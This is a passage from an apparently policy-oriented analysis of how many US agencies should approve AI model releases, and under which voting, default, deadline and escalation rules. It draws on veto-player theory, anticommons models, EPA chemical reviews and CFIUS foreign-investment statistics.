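| 2 | 15 | 10% | 20 | 20% |
| 3 | 18 | 14% | 30 | 42% |
| 5 | 23 | 23% | 50 | 82% |

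On average, five parallel reviews take a little more than twice as long as one, but they are more than four times as likely to miss a 30-day deadline. These figures depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 10 days, any number of parallel reviews would also take 10 days.

Agencies may also ask for changes, which can take more time than the reviews themselves. Suppose each agency has a one-in-five chance of demanding a change, and any change sends the model back to all of them for one more round. The process then takes an average of 12 days with one agency, 27 with three reviewing in parallel, and 38 with five.

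An official who agrees with everyone who has already signed has no effect on the terms but still takes 10 days. Unless that official notices something the others missed, the extra sign-off brings only delay.

### Charging for consent

A veto also lets its holder ask for something in return. The legal scholar Michael Heller described an "anticommons", in which too many people have the right to keep others out and a resource goes to waste. He had noticed that many buildings in Moscow stood empty after 1990 while kiosks filled the streets. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several people.

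In *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), Buchanan and Yoon turned Heller's idea into a formal model. They imagine a parking lot beside a village where one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. Suppose a place is worth $12 when the lot is empty and loses ten cents of value with each car that parks. If parking were free, 120 cars would come, and the lot would be so crowded that drivers might as well use the free parking a mile away.

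A single owner does best by charging $6, which attracts 60 cars and brings in $360. If two people each sell one of two required permits, each does best by charging $4. Drivers then pay $8, only 40 cars come, and the sellers earn $320 in total. Three sellers would charge $3 each, attract 30 cars and earn $270 in total, while five would charge $2 each, attract 20 cars and earn $200. With n sellers, the lot attracts 1/(n + 1) of the cars that would come if parking were free.

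This can happen even if no seller is greedy. Each charges less than a single owner would, but ignores the income the other sellers lose when a driver goes elsewhere.

Buchanan and Yoon extend the argument to official permits. An investor in Sardinia wanted to build a seaside and hunting resort but needed consent from several regional agencies, including the tourist board, a hotel agency and the wildlife agency. An agency that reviews AI models would probably ask for something other than money, such as early access for its own staff, a ban on some customers or a filter on certain subjects. Each request might be modest, but the developer would have to meet them all.

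Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that the analogy is loose. Officials may not be trying to get as much as they can, and the law may let them refuse only with cause. But they also mention a harder case, the "genuine zealot" who cares about one objective and accepts no compensation for giving way.

Permit sellers can avoid the problem by agreeing on a joint price. Buchanan and Yoon assume this isn't feasible, but agreement should be easier for agencies that answer to one president. A lead agency with authority to settle a single list of conditions could remove much of the problem.

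*The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) argues that the formal model is incorrect even on conventional economic assumptions, and that single ownership is a misleading remedy when the resource is knowledge. There is good reason to doubt the remedy for software, at least. Charging for a crowded parking lot helps by keeping some cars out, but an additional user of an AI model takes little away from other users if there is enough computing power. Even a single gatekeeper could therefore restrict access too much.

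### The evidence from lawmaking

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999) tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. As Tsebelis expected, coalitions whose parties held more distant views passed fewer significant laws. In the 2002 book he adds that countries with many veto players pass more laws overall, most of them minor. If agencies behave similarly, a developer can expect many small changes to its terms and few large ones.

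The effect was small, however. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, calculates that the most divided government produced about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. Even that relationship is not statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four stayed in office long enough to accumulate laws.

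Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis had to place parties on a general left-right scale using experts' rough judgments, so if the prediction had failed, readers could reasonably have blamed the scale.

It is also hard to identify the veto players. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a launch because officials asked it to, though no law gave them a veto. An analyst who is free to add such players after every delay can explain any delay. Ganghof cites a study of British pension reform in which a powerful government made concessions that the theory did not predict. The researcher explained them by dividing the government into several players.

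Until the Single European Act of 1987, any member government could in practice block a common European law. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis notes that hundreds of measures followed and that Europe completed its single market within five years. But the governments that changed the rule presumably wanted the single market as well, so the rule change can't explain all of this progress.

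Veto players also refuse less often than one might expect from the theory. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don’t Veto Players Use Their Power?*, point out that the EU has adopted more than 90% of the European Commission's proposals for decades, even as more countries joined. They studied 48 proposals and found that the Commission tends to avoid proposals that would divide governments. When governments still disagreed about how far to go, they could trade support on one proposal for support on another in the same field or period.

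A low refusal rate would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of agency sign-offs, since developers may have weakened their applications in advance. Agencies that review the same few developers every few months also have many chances to trade a concession on one model for a concession on the next. Tsebelis leaves such side payments out of his theory because almost any outcome could pass with them. These trades would get more models released, but on terms that partly reflect an unrelated deal.

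### From laws to permits

In lawmaking, the status quo often lies between the players' preferred outcomes, so any change pleases some and displeases others. Under a sign-off rule, the default is no release, which is one end of the scale. Any agency that wants a release prefers one on some terms to none, so a deal is always possible unless one agency's ideal is 10, meaning no release. The theory therefore predicts strict terms for new models more often than deadlock. If release were the default, a strict agency would lose most of its leverage.

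Deadlock returns after the launch. Suppose the agencies have agreed on 6, and any change to the terms needs all three signatures. The commerce and finance agencies want to loosen the terms and the intelligence agency wants to tighten them, so nothing changes. Conditions that officials accept as a temporary compromise may therefore last a long time.

Agencies may also reject release terms even when they prefer those terms to no release. Ganghof describes opposition parties that reject a compromise because voters would give the government the credit. He measures willingness to compromise with a "sacrifice ratio", the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the default. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1.

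Officials have reasons to go lower. An intelligence official who approves a loose release can expect blame if the model causes harm, and a commerce official who accepts harsh terms can expect complaints from industry. If all three agencies have a ratio of 0.5, the commerce agency will accept nothing above 6.5 and the intelligence agency nothing below 7. The model then stays unreleased, although all three would prefer terms of 7 to no release if they set the blame aside.

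The theory takes each player's preferences as fixed, but testing a model can change them. Ganghof gives an example from taxation. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, governments of the left and right followed, and he argues that finance ministers had changed their beliefs about what high rates would do. Reassuring test results might similarly move the intelligence agency from 8 to 4, and evidence that a model can break into hospital networks might move all three agencies to 9. The theory fits best where agencies disagree about something that tests can't settle, such as whether foreign companies should have access.

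A strict agency may also lead developers to make better proposals. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2023) models proposers who can spend money on a proposal's quality, meaning features that everyone values. Each player's satisfaction equals the proposal's quality minus the square of the distance between the proposal and the policy that player most prefers. For an AI developer, quality might mean stronger safeguards or more convincing test evidence.

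The intelligence agency, whose ideal on the release scale is 8, rates no release at −4 and a release at 5 with no added quality at −9, so the developer needs to add more than 5 units of quality to get its approval. If the agency's ideal were 9, the developer would need to add more than 15, and might give up. Hirsch and Shotts find that somewhat extreme veto players can lead to better and more moderate proposals, but very extreme ones stop development. This is a good reply to the claim that approvals mainly cause delay, at least where developers know what a strict agency wants and are able to provide it.

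Tsebelis takes no position on whether blocking change is good. He observes that people who like the status quo should like institutions that preserve it. When the status quo is no release, the value of a strict agency depends on how dangerous the model is, which the winset does not measure.

### The objection in the AI debate

Critics of American model review combine these arguments with a distrust of government. The New York Times reported in May 2026, before Trump signed the order, that the White House was considering an interagency review of new models. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, an article for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Loesel (2026) called this a "bureaucratic bottleneck" that "invites political capture". He argued that an administration that stands between a company and its revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for safeguards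 against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel bases the warning on China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for generative AI in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until models satisfied them on safety and ideology, and registration became licensing. This is evidence that an approval power can grow, but that danger exists with one agency as well as with five. Loesel instead favours voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's centre a few weeks before release.

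Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly to arbitrary decisions. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, he described a "vibe shift" in the administration towards "taking down Anthropic" and worried about "politically unfavored actors" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the "escalation of government intervention" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026).

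In August, Thierer predicted a "de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden, in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The article also reported a fear in the industry that companies outside the White House briefing would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Thierer's complaint fits Miller's analysis, since companies can't tailor an application to reviewers without knowing what they will accept. Publishing the criteria would address much of this complaint without reducing the number of reviewers.

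Some officials worry more about China. According to Loesel, Trump rescinded Biden's requirement that developers share safety test results partly because it threatened to slow innovation and cede the American lead. The same concern about speed came up in the argument over how long the review period in the 2026 order should be.

The waiting-time figures support this fear if agencies review models in sequence or keep sending them back, but much less if they review in parallel to a firm deadline. A developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so a late launch reduces its revenue and user feedback more directly than it slows its technical progress. The commercial risk is probably greatest abroad, where customers who can't count on access to an American model have a reason to build on a Chinese one.

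## The case that the rules of approval matter more than the number of approvers

The arguments so far concern how many agencies must approve a release and how much their views differ. Another argument is that procedure can change the outcome even when the agencies and their views stay the same. Three agencies that have read the same test report might approve a model's release on lenient terms, approve it on strict terms or hold the model back, depending on how they vote, who drafts the terms and what happens if they disagree or miss a deadline.

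### Reversing the default outcome

In the earlier example, commerce, finance and intelligence agencies with ideals of 3, 5 and 8 could agree only on terms between 6 and 10, because the model stayed unreleased unless all three signed. Suppose instead that the company may release the model without restrictions, an outcome of 0, unless all three agree on something else. The commerce agency's ideal is 3 points from 0, so it would prefer no restrictions to terms stricter than 6. The other two would accept anything up to 10. The agencies can therefore agree only on outcomes between 0 and 6, and the most lenient agency, rather than the strictest, now sets the limit.

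Adding an agency also has a different effect. A fourth agency with an ideal of 9 would have tightened the terms before but now has no effect, while one with an ideal of 2 lowers the strictest possible terms from 6 to 4. If the model is released whenever the agencies fail to agree, adding cautious agencies doesn't tighten the terms.

The result also depends on who drafts the terms. The table shows roughly the best terms each agency can get if it makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

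| Who drafts the terms | Default is no release | Default is unrestricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce agency (ideal 3) | 6 | 3 |
| Finance agency (ideal 5) | 6 | 5 |
| Intelligence agency (ideal 8) | 8 | 6 |

By the absorption rule, further agencies with ideals between 3 and 8 would change none of these figures.

### A default that Congress reversed

Congress made a change like this for new industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it made a new chemical, but it could start after 90 days whether or not the agency had reviewed the chemical, as EDF, an environmental group, explains. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a finding on the chemical's safety. The EPA was the only approver under both rules, so the number of approvers can't explain what followed.

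EPA (2016) expected to reach final or interim decisions on new submissions within 90 days. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the agency typically met that limit less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. In January 2026, the American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents manufacturers, counted 446 new chemicals under review, of which 409 had been waiting more than 90 days and 307 at least a year.

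Part of the reason is that the new default created far more work. Under the old law, EPA made risk determinations on only about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from further review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It now has to make one for every submission. GAO found that EPA struggled to recruit and develop the staff it needed, so the case can't show how a well-staffed agency would have coped.

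The outcomes fit the prediction that a no-release default leads to strict terms more often than to refusals. By April 2025, the EPA had closed 2,267 cases under the new law. It allowed 1,001 chemicals with restrictions and 777 without, and it blocked only 23. A federal court later cancelled the orders blocking nine of those. Companies withdrew the other 466, some perhaps because they expected a refusal or could not wait.

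It is harder to tell whether the public is safer. The EPA now examines every new chemical, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* notes that delay could favour existing chemicals over new ones that may be safer. Similarly, customers could keep using an older AI model while one with better safeguards waits for approval.

### Unanimity or majority

The default matters much less if approval requires only two of the three agencies. If any agency may propose an amendment, terms of 5 win whichever default applies, because two agencies prefer 5 to anything stricter and two prefer it to anything looser. Tsebelis describes Europe's move to qualified majority voting as turning many veto players into a single collective one. The choice of agencies still matters, because adding agencies at 8 and 9 would move the middle position from 5 to 8.

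A voting rule also changes how often reviewers make mistakes as a group. In the earlier calculation, each reviewer independently passed a dangerous model 30% of the time and objected to a safe one 10% of the time.

| Rule | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, one objection blocks | 2.7% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, two objections block | 22% | 2.8% |
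| Five reviewers, one objection blocks | 0.24% | 41% |
| Five reviewers, two objections block | 3.1% | 8.1% |

Five reviewers who need two objections to block a release catch almost as many dangerous models as three reviewers with a veto each, and they hold back less than a third as many safe ones. This only partly supports the view that the rules matter more than the number of approvers, because three reviewers can't match that result under any voting rule.

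Requiring two objections to block a release is risky when agencies know different things. If only one agency has staff who can tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the others could outvote the only reviewer who understands the danger. A majority rule suits agencies that use different tests to answer the same question, while a veto makes more sense for an agency that knows things the others don't.

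### A lead agency and a duty to give reasons

Governments can rarely choose freely how many agencies are involved. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average American law gives authority to almost three executive agencies. The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging agencies is seldom the answer, because Congress rarely agrees to it and it may only move the disagreement inside a single agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed the work of more than forty agencies, yet disputes over who handles drug trafficking and immigration persisted. Freeman and Rossi conclude that the number of regulators may matter less than how well officials coordinate and share information.

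A law can give one agency several levels of power over another's decision. It may allow the deciding agency to consult the other agency, or require it to. It may also require the deciding agency to respond publicly to the other agency's advice, or to follow that advice unless it can justify departing from it. The other agency has to agree only if the law gives it a veto.

Their best example of a change in rules is the permitting of power lines across federal land, which can need approval from many agencies. In 2005, Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and the next year nine agencies signed an agreement that put the department in the lead. The agreement had little effect, and companies still went from one agency to the next. In 2009, the nine signed a new agreement that replaced the one-by-one reviews with a joint review, set timelines and required a single record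 of the evidence. It also gave the lead to the departments that managed the land, or to the main energy regulator for projects elsewhere.

The episode suggests that naming a lead agency achieves little unless the rules also give it a timetable and a shared file. The evidence that the second agreement worked is weaker, because the agreement was only two or three years old when Freeman and Rossi wrote, and Freeman had worked at the White House on several of the initiatives they discuss.

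A lead agency can also control the outcome. If the other agencies may only advise, the terms in the example will be 3 when the commerce agency leads and 8 when the intelligence agency leads, however many agencies are consulted. TechTarget (2026) called it unusual that the Treasury, instead of Homeland Security's cyber agency, leads under the American AI order, and took it as a sign that the work may focus on protecting banks. Freeman and Rossi concede that one powerful agency may dominate a shared process and get the result it would have reached alone.

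They also describe a remedy used in licensing hydroelectric dams. The federal energy regulator must ask other agencies for recommendations, and it may reject one only if it believes following it would conflict with the law. It must then publish findings to support that conclusion. The other agencies have no veto, but they have considerable influence because the regulator must justify any refusal.

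A duty to consult can work as a veto. Agencies planning a major project must consult federal wildlife officials about endangered species. Formally, those officials only give advice, but an agency that disregards it risks penalties and defeat in court. Freeman and Rossi therefore judge a consultation rule by how it works in practice.

A duty to give reasons works best when courts and the public can read them. Because the American review is secret, officials could hardly publish their full reasons for a decision. They could still give written reasons to congressional committees or a judge with security clearance, but a developer would have less chance to challenge a mistake.

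### What a review clock does

Most proposals for faster review include a deadline. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* finds that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly. Agencies working to a deadline are also more likely to issue rules without first seeking the usual public comment. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, add that agencies regularly miss the deadlines Congress sets and sometimes never issue the rule.

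A deadline has more force if the law also specifies what happens when it passes. Many European countries treat an agency's silence as approval in some fields and as refusal in others. In 2006, the EU adopted silent approval as the basic rule for licences to provide services, with exceptions for overriding public interests. *Silence is Golden?* (de Graaf and Hoogstra, 2013) sets out the main objection, that silent approval may sacrifice the interest the licence exists to protect. Spain made so many exceptions to its rule that silence more often meant refusal. In England, Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent* excludes applications that could affect public safety, health, animal welfare or the environment. A government that applied silent approval to potentially dangerous AI models would be using it for the kind of risk that others have chosen to exclude.

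*Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb* (Schueler, Blekemolen and colleagues, 2013), a study commissioned by the Dutch government, examined silent approval through a survey of 253 public bodies and 16 interviews. Few applicants received a permit through silence, but the rule had a fairly strong preventive effect because officials didn't want to be responsible for harm from a permit nobody had checked. However, the quality of decisions sometimes came under pressure, and officials more often misused their power to pause the decision deadline. These findings rest mainly on what officials reported about their own work.

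The harm from silent approval depends on how many reviews finish in time. Suppose three of the reviewers above each have a veto and a 30-day deadline, and review times vary as in the earlier waiting-time example. The table compares reviews that would take 10 days on average with reviews that would take 30.

| What silence means on day 30 | False approvals, 10-day reviews | False refusals, 10-day reviews | False approvals, 30-day reviews | False refusals, 30-day reviews |
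|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the review continues | 2.7% | 27% | 2.7% | 27% |
| Approval | 3.8% | 26% | 17% | 18% |
| Refusal | 2.3% | 37% | 0.7% | 82% |

Counting a missed deadline as approval reduces safety only slightly when reviewers are quick. When they are slow, it lets through about six times as many dangerous models as a review with no time limit, while counting a missed deadline as refusal blocks most safe models. Automatic approval may let through even more dangerous models than this, because they probably take longer to review than harmless ones.

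Agencies can also get around deadlines. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the EPA's 90-day review period begins only once staff have accepted a notice as complete. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that the agency often gets the applicant's permission to exceed the 180 days the law allows. Applicants may feel unable to refuse. Schueler and colleagues found that Dutch citizens and companies often chose not to use the legal tools against late decisions, partly to stay on good terms with the authorities. An AI developer that expects to face the same officials with its next model has the same reason to agree to a delay.

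Deadlines can also put pressure on reviewers. The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, received complaints that managers pushed staff to put deadlines ahead of risks. It found no evidence that the agency had made the 90-day limit an explicit performance standard, though informal pressure could exist without one.

Lawmakers can limit how often an agency may pause its review deadline and require it to publish each extension. They can also require that unfinished or disputed cases go to someone more senior instead of being automatically approved or refused.

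### Escalation to a superior

Escalation breaks a deadlock, but the prospect of it also changes what the agencies will agree to beforehand. If the three agencies know that a White House official who prefers terms of 4 will decide when they can't, the commerce agency will accept nothing stricter than 4, and the other two will accept nothing looser. The official's preference becomes the outcome even if the agencies never escalate the case.

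The agencies can agree on a wider range of terms when they can't predict the superior's decision. If the superior is equally likely to choose 2 or 8, and each agency cares about its average distance from the result, all three prefer any terms between 5 and 6 to escalating. The agencies may therefore settle most cases themselves if they can escalate but can't predict the result.

The main objection is that escalation moves the decision from technical staff to politicians, who may weigh a company's political standing along with the test results. Companies may also try to trigger an escalation themselves. Freeman and Rossi cite reports that large banks' appeals to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve weakened the agency that insures deposits when it tried to deal with bad mortgages and failing banks.

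Supporters can reply that disputes reach politicians anyway, and that a formal route at least shows who decided. This reply is stronger if the superior must sign a written decision and answer the objecting agency's evidence. Conversely, Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress requires agencies to coordinate without presidential oversight, responsibility can become unclear and the agencies may become less answerable to the president. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one wants the president to control the result.

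### Three factual questions

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts, and evidence from other kinds of approval can help to settle it.

Under the veto-player argument, each added agency whose views differ from the others' should bring longer waits and more demands. If rules matter more, an extra agency should add little time when it reviews a shared file at the same time as the others and faces a deadline with consequences for missing it. The slowest cases deserve as much attention as the average, since one late signature can hold up a launch.

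The case for redundancy depends on whether added reviewers bring new evidence. One test is how often an added agency finds a danger that the others missed, and how often that finding changes the decision. An agency that reads the same report and asks for different terms may be pursuing a legitimate interest, but it doesn't make the judgment about danger more reliable.

Longer reviews could make products safer by catching more dangers, or they could just mean that files wait longer on officials' desks. Comparing the harm that follows fast and slow approvals may not show which is true, because agencies tend to spend more time on the products that worry them most. A slow review may therefore be followed by more harm even if the extra time prevented some of it.

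## Foreign-investment review: what the CFIUS record shows

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975, is a group of nine federal agencies that may examine a foreign company's purchase of an American one for risks to national security. Its review resembles the new one for AI models in that companies mostly file voluntarily, much of the evidence is secret, and officials usually attach conditions to a risky deal instead of refusing it. CFIUS works to legal deadlines and publishes statistics every year, so its record is a good place to look for the delay and bargaining that veto player theory predicts. But nearly every deal goes to the same nine voting members, so the statistics can't show how much faster a review by two or three would be.

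### How the committee decides

The Treasury chairs the committee. The other voting members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Department take part without a vote. Under a 2024 law, the Agriculture Secretary joins for deals that involve farming.

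The committee generally picks at least one agency with relevant expertise to lead each case alongside the Treasury, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024). For a maker of radar parts, that agency would probably be the Department of Defense. The lead agencies also negotiate any mitigation agreement with the companies.

CFIUS clears a deal only when no national security concern remains unresolved, so members look for consensus and, according to the law firm Linklaters, work very hard to reach it. If they can't, they may refer the deal to the president, who alone can block it. An unsatisfied agency can therefore prevent the committee from clearing a deal, but it can't block the deal by itself.

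Most companies have no duty to file with CFIUS, and by default their deals can go ahead. But clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not normally reopen the case. Without it, officials can review a deal even after it closes, and the president can order the buyer to sell. A buyer with any reason to worry would be unwise to close without an answer, so for these buyers filing is in practice close to mandatory.

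### The clocks

A company can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If the agencies need more time, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days. They can extend it once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, as they did for eight notices in 2025. If they refer the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide. The process takes at most 120 days after CFIUS accepts a notice.

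The table compares the limits with the times CFIUS reports for 2025. Reported times slightly exceed the limits when a deadline falls on a weekend or holiday.

| How the case closed | Legal limit | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 30.1 | 30 |
| Notice, in review | 45 days | 45.4 | 45 |
| Notice, in investigation | 90 days in total | 82.8 | 91 |

The agencies seem to meet their deadlines but rarely finish early, perhaps because one of the nine is usually still working near the end, or because nobody gains by signing sooner. The time limit therefore seems to be the usual length of a review as well as its maximum. An AI review with a 30-day limit might likewise take 30 days for most models, including harmless ones.

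These times still compare well with the EPA's for reviewing new chemicals, although the EPA had no other agency to wait for. The nine CFIUS agencies have a deadline that ends with a referral to the president, while the EPA's deadline had no such consequence. The two reviews involve different work and different staff, but the comparison supports the view that rules matter more than the number of approvers.

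Some of the wait comes before the formal review period begins, however. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on a draft notice and another 3.44 to accept the final version. These averages exclude the time companies spent revising their drafts.

CFIUS deadlines also pause when Congress fails to fund the agencies. They paused for 43 days during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and for four days the next winter. From 14 February to 30 April 2026, only parts of Homeland Security, one of the nine members, lacked funding, but the law paused the deadlines for every pending case. For those 76 days, no company could count on an answer by a fixed date. When approval is shared, one member's failure to function can hold up the rest. The waiting-time calculations left out this kind of delay, and the averages in the table exclude all of these days.

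### Ten years of notices

CFIUS reports how many notices went to investigation, how many the companies withdrew, and how many reached the president. Subtraction gives a rough count of the notices CFIUS cleared at each stage.

| Year | Notices | Cleared in review | Cleared after investigation | Withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 87 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | 61 | 101 | 74 | 1 |
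| 2018 | 229 | 69 | 93 | 66 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 118 | 82 | 30 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 98 | 59 | 29 | 1 |
| 2021 | 272 | 140 | 58 | 74 | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 122 | 76 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 105 | 71 | 57 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 93 | 65 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 90 | 54 | 61 | 2 |

Over the decade, CFIUS cleared about 43% of notices in the first review and another 32% after an investigation. Companies withdrew about 25%, and presidents decided less than 0.5%.

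The share of cases cleared in the first review rose from 30% in 2018 to 51% in 2019. Congress had lengthened that review from 30 to 45 days in 2018, which probably explains much of the change, since the agencies had more time to finish cases without sending them to the second stage. A very short first deadline may not save time if officials respond by opening a longer inquiry.

The committee stops more deals than the nine presidential decisions show. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS found no conditions that would remove the risk or because they rejected the conditions it proposed. With the two presidential blocks, that makes nine security refusals, about 4% of notices. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) notes that security-driven abandonments rose in 2025 and argues that bad outcomes are now more common than at any time since the 2018 reform.

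### Withdrawing and refiling

Withdrawing a notice usually doesn't end a deal. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. In 2024, they withdrew 49 and refiled 42, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* (2025).

Suppose that on day 88 of a 90-day process, a company and the agencies still disagree about conditions. With CFIUS's agreement, the company withdraws its filing and submits the same deal again, which restarts the clock. If the agencies then clear the deal at the end of the new 45-day review, it has spent 133 days before the committee, plus the time needed to accept the second filing. The agencies have missed no deadline, and the delay does not appear in the averages because the statistics list two notices, one withdrawn and one closed in 45 days.

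Refiling may also inflate CFIUS's headline clearance rate. The committee says that in 2025 it cleared 67% of transactions within the 30-day declaration period or the first 45-day review. It cleared 92 of 140 declarations and roughly 90 of 207 notices at those stages, which is only 52% of filings. CFIUS probably counted each deal once, because the rate rises to 66% without the 37 notices that companies refiled within the year and the 36 declarations for which CFIUS asked for a full notice. If so, some of the quick clearances may have come on a second filing.

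Refiling has become more common. Between 2016 and 2020, 27% to 41% of investigations ended in withdrawal, depending on the year. Since 2021 the range has been 42% to 55%. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) thinks the government shutdown probably contributed to the rise in 2025, but the shutdown can't explain the higher rates in the years before it.

CFIUS says most withdrawals come after it has told the companies that their deal poses a risk, because they want more time to consider the terms it proposes. This is the bargaining that critics of multiple approvals describe. The companies could refuse to withdraw and force the agencies to clear the deal or refer it to the president, but the president might block it. A withdrawal also lets the agencies avoid a referral that would show the White House their disagreement. Both sides therefore have reasons to restart the review, though the companies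 usually have more to lose from waiting because their financing and closing date are at stake. A rule that took effect after November 2024 strengthens the agencies' position by letting them set deadlines for companies to answer their proposed terms, according to CFIUS.

The delay at least falls on the right deals. The agencies clear many filings in 30 or 45 days, and the long cases are mostly those in which they believe they have found a risk. But the record can't show how much of the extra time the agencies spend understanding the risk and how much they spend negotiating terms, or whether a single agency would have needed less time for either.

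### A fast track for known investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for faster review of investors from allied countries. The Treasury announced a Known Investor Program in May and began a pilot that year. In February 2026 it asked for public comments on the program's design (Cleary Gottlieb, *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

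The proposed Known Investor Program would let CFIUS collect information about an investor before it files a particular deal. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists the proposed criteria, which include a history of CFIUS filings, a clean compliance record and few ties to adversary countries. The Treasury presents the program as a way to save work and has not proposed taking away any agency's say. Much of the gain may come from asking questions before the review clock starts.

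*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the danger of trusting a buyer because of its nationality. CFIUS once flagged a plan by a German drug company, owned by a Chinese investment firm, to buy another German company with operations in the United States.

A similar fast track for AI developers would be attractive because the same few companies return for review every few months. It could save time on questions about a company's security practices or ownership, which change slowly. Applying it to the model itself would be riskier. An investor changes little between deals, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and a developer's clean record is weak evidence about those.

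### Errors that outsiders can hardly see

These figures don't show whether CFIUS makes good decisions. A false approval would be a cleared deal that later harmed national security, for example by giving a foreign intelligence service access to a supplier's designs. The harm might take years to appear, and the government would probably keep it secret. CFIUS must tell Congress each year whether there is credible evidence of a coordinated foreign strategy to buy American makers of critical technology. Its public report for 2025 says only that it can't give a meaningful unclassified summary.

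False refusals are just as hard to find, because when a president blocks a deal, nobody learns whether the buyer would have behaved well. If CFIUS clears a deal on conditions and nothing goes wrong, the conditions may have worked, or the buyer may never have meant any harm. Even someone with access to every classified file would struggle to tell these cases apart.

The CFIUS record therefore shows much more about speed and bargaining than about the quality of decisions. CFIUS doesn't publish how often one agency caught a danger that the others had missed, so its public statistics can neither confirm nor refute the redundancy argument.

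CFIUS could compare farming deals, which now go to ten members, with other deals, most of which go to nine. It could measure how long each group takes, how often the agencies demand conditions, and whether the Agriculture Department raises risks that nobody else had noticed. Farming deals differ from others in more than their reviewers, but this comparison would still be more informative than the present averages.

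### Mitigation agreements in practice

CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices in 2025, about 12%, the same share as the year before. Only 15 of the 25 were agreements or orders that let a deal go ahead. Most of the rest covered interim risks or deals that the companies were abandoning.

The terms can require a company to keep its foreign owner out of certain computer systems, keep production in the United States, or get approval before foreign visitors enter a site. GAO looked at 19 agreements, too few to represent all of them. Seventeen required the company to hire staff who met set criteria, such as a security officer. One gave the company 14 days to nominate an officer who was a resident U.S. citizen with no other nationality and who could qualify for a Secret clearance. Sixteen gave officials the right to inspect, and eight required the company to hire an outside auditor or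 monitor at its own expense.

CFIUS mitigation agreements accumulate because they generally have no end date. GAO counted about five in force in 2000 and almost 230 in 2022, roughly four times as many as in 2012. There were 234 at the end of 2025. The Defense Department aims to give each case officer about 15 agreements. At that ratio, 234 agreements would need about 16 officers, or 31 if two agencies monitored each one, as they usually do for agreements made since 2019.

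A 2018 GAO audit had already found that the growing volume and complexity of deals, together with staffing constraints, may have limited the agencies' ability to check compliance. Another GAO audit that year found that the Defense Department had trouble developing and monitoring agreements. By 2024, five of the member agencies had added monitoring staff, and the Treasury planned to roughly double its own. But the Treasury had based its plan on an estimate rather than a proper assessment of its needs, and the agencies had not coordinated their hiring.

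The number of inspections has since risen and then fallen sharply. Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025) reported 79 site visits in 2024, up from 43 the year before, and four fines for breaches of agreements. In 2025, CFIUS reported 40 visits, or about one for every six agreements. MLex (2026) contrasts this with statements from Biden's Treasury telling companies to expect more visits. The autumn shutdown covered only about an eighth of the year, so it can't explain a fall of almost half.

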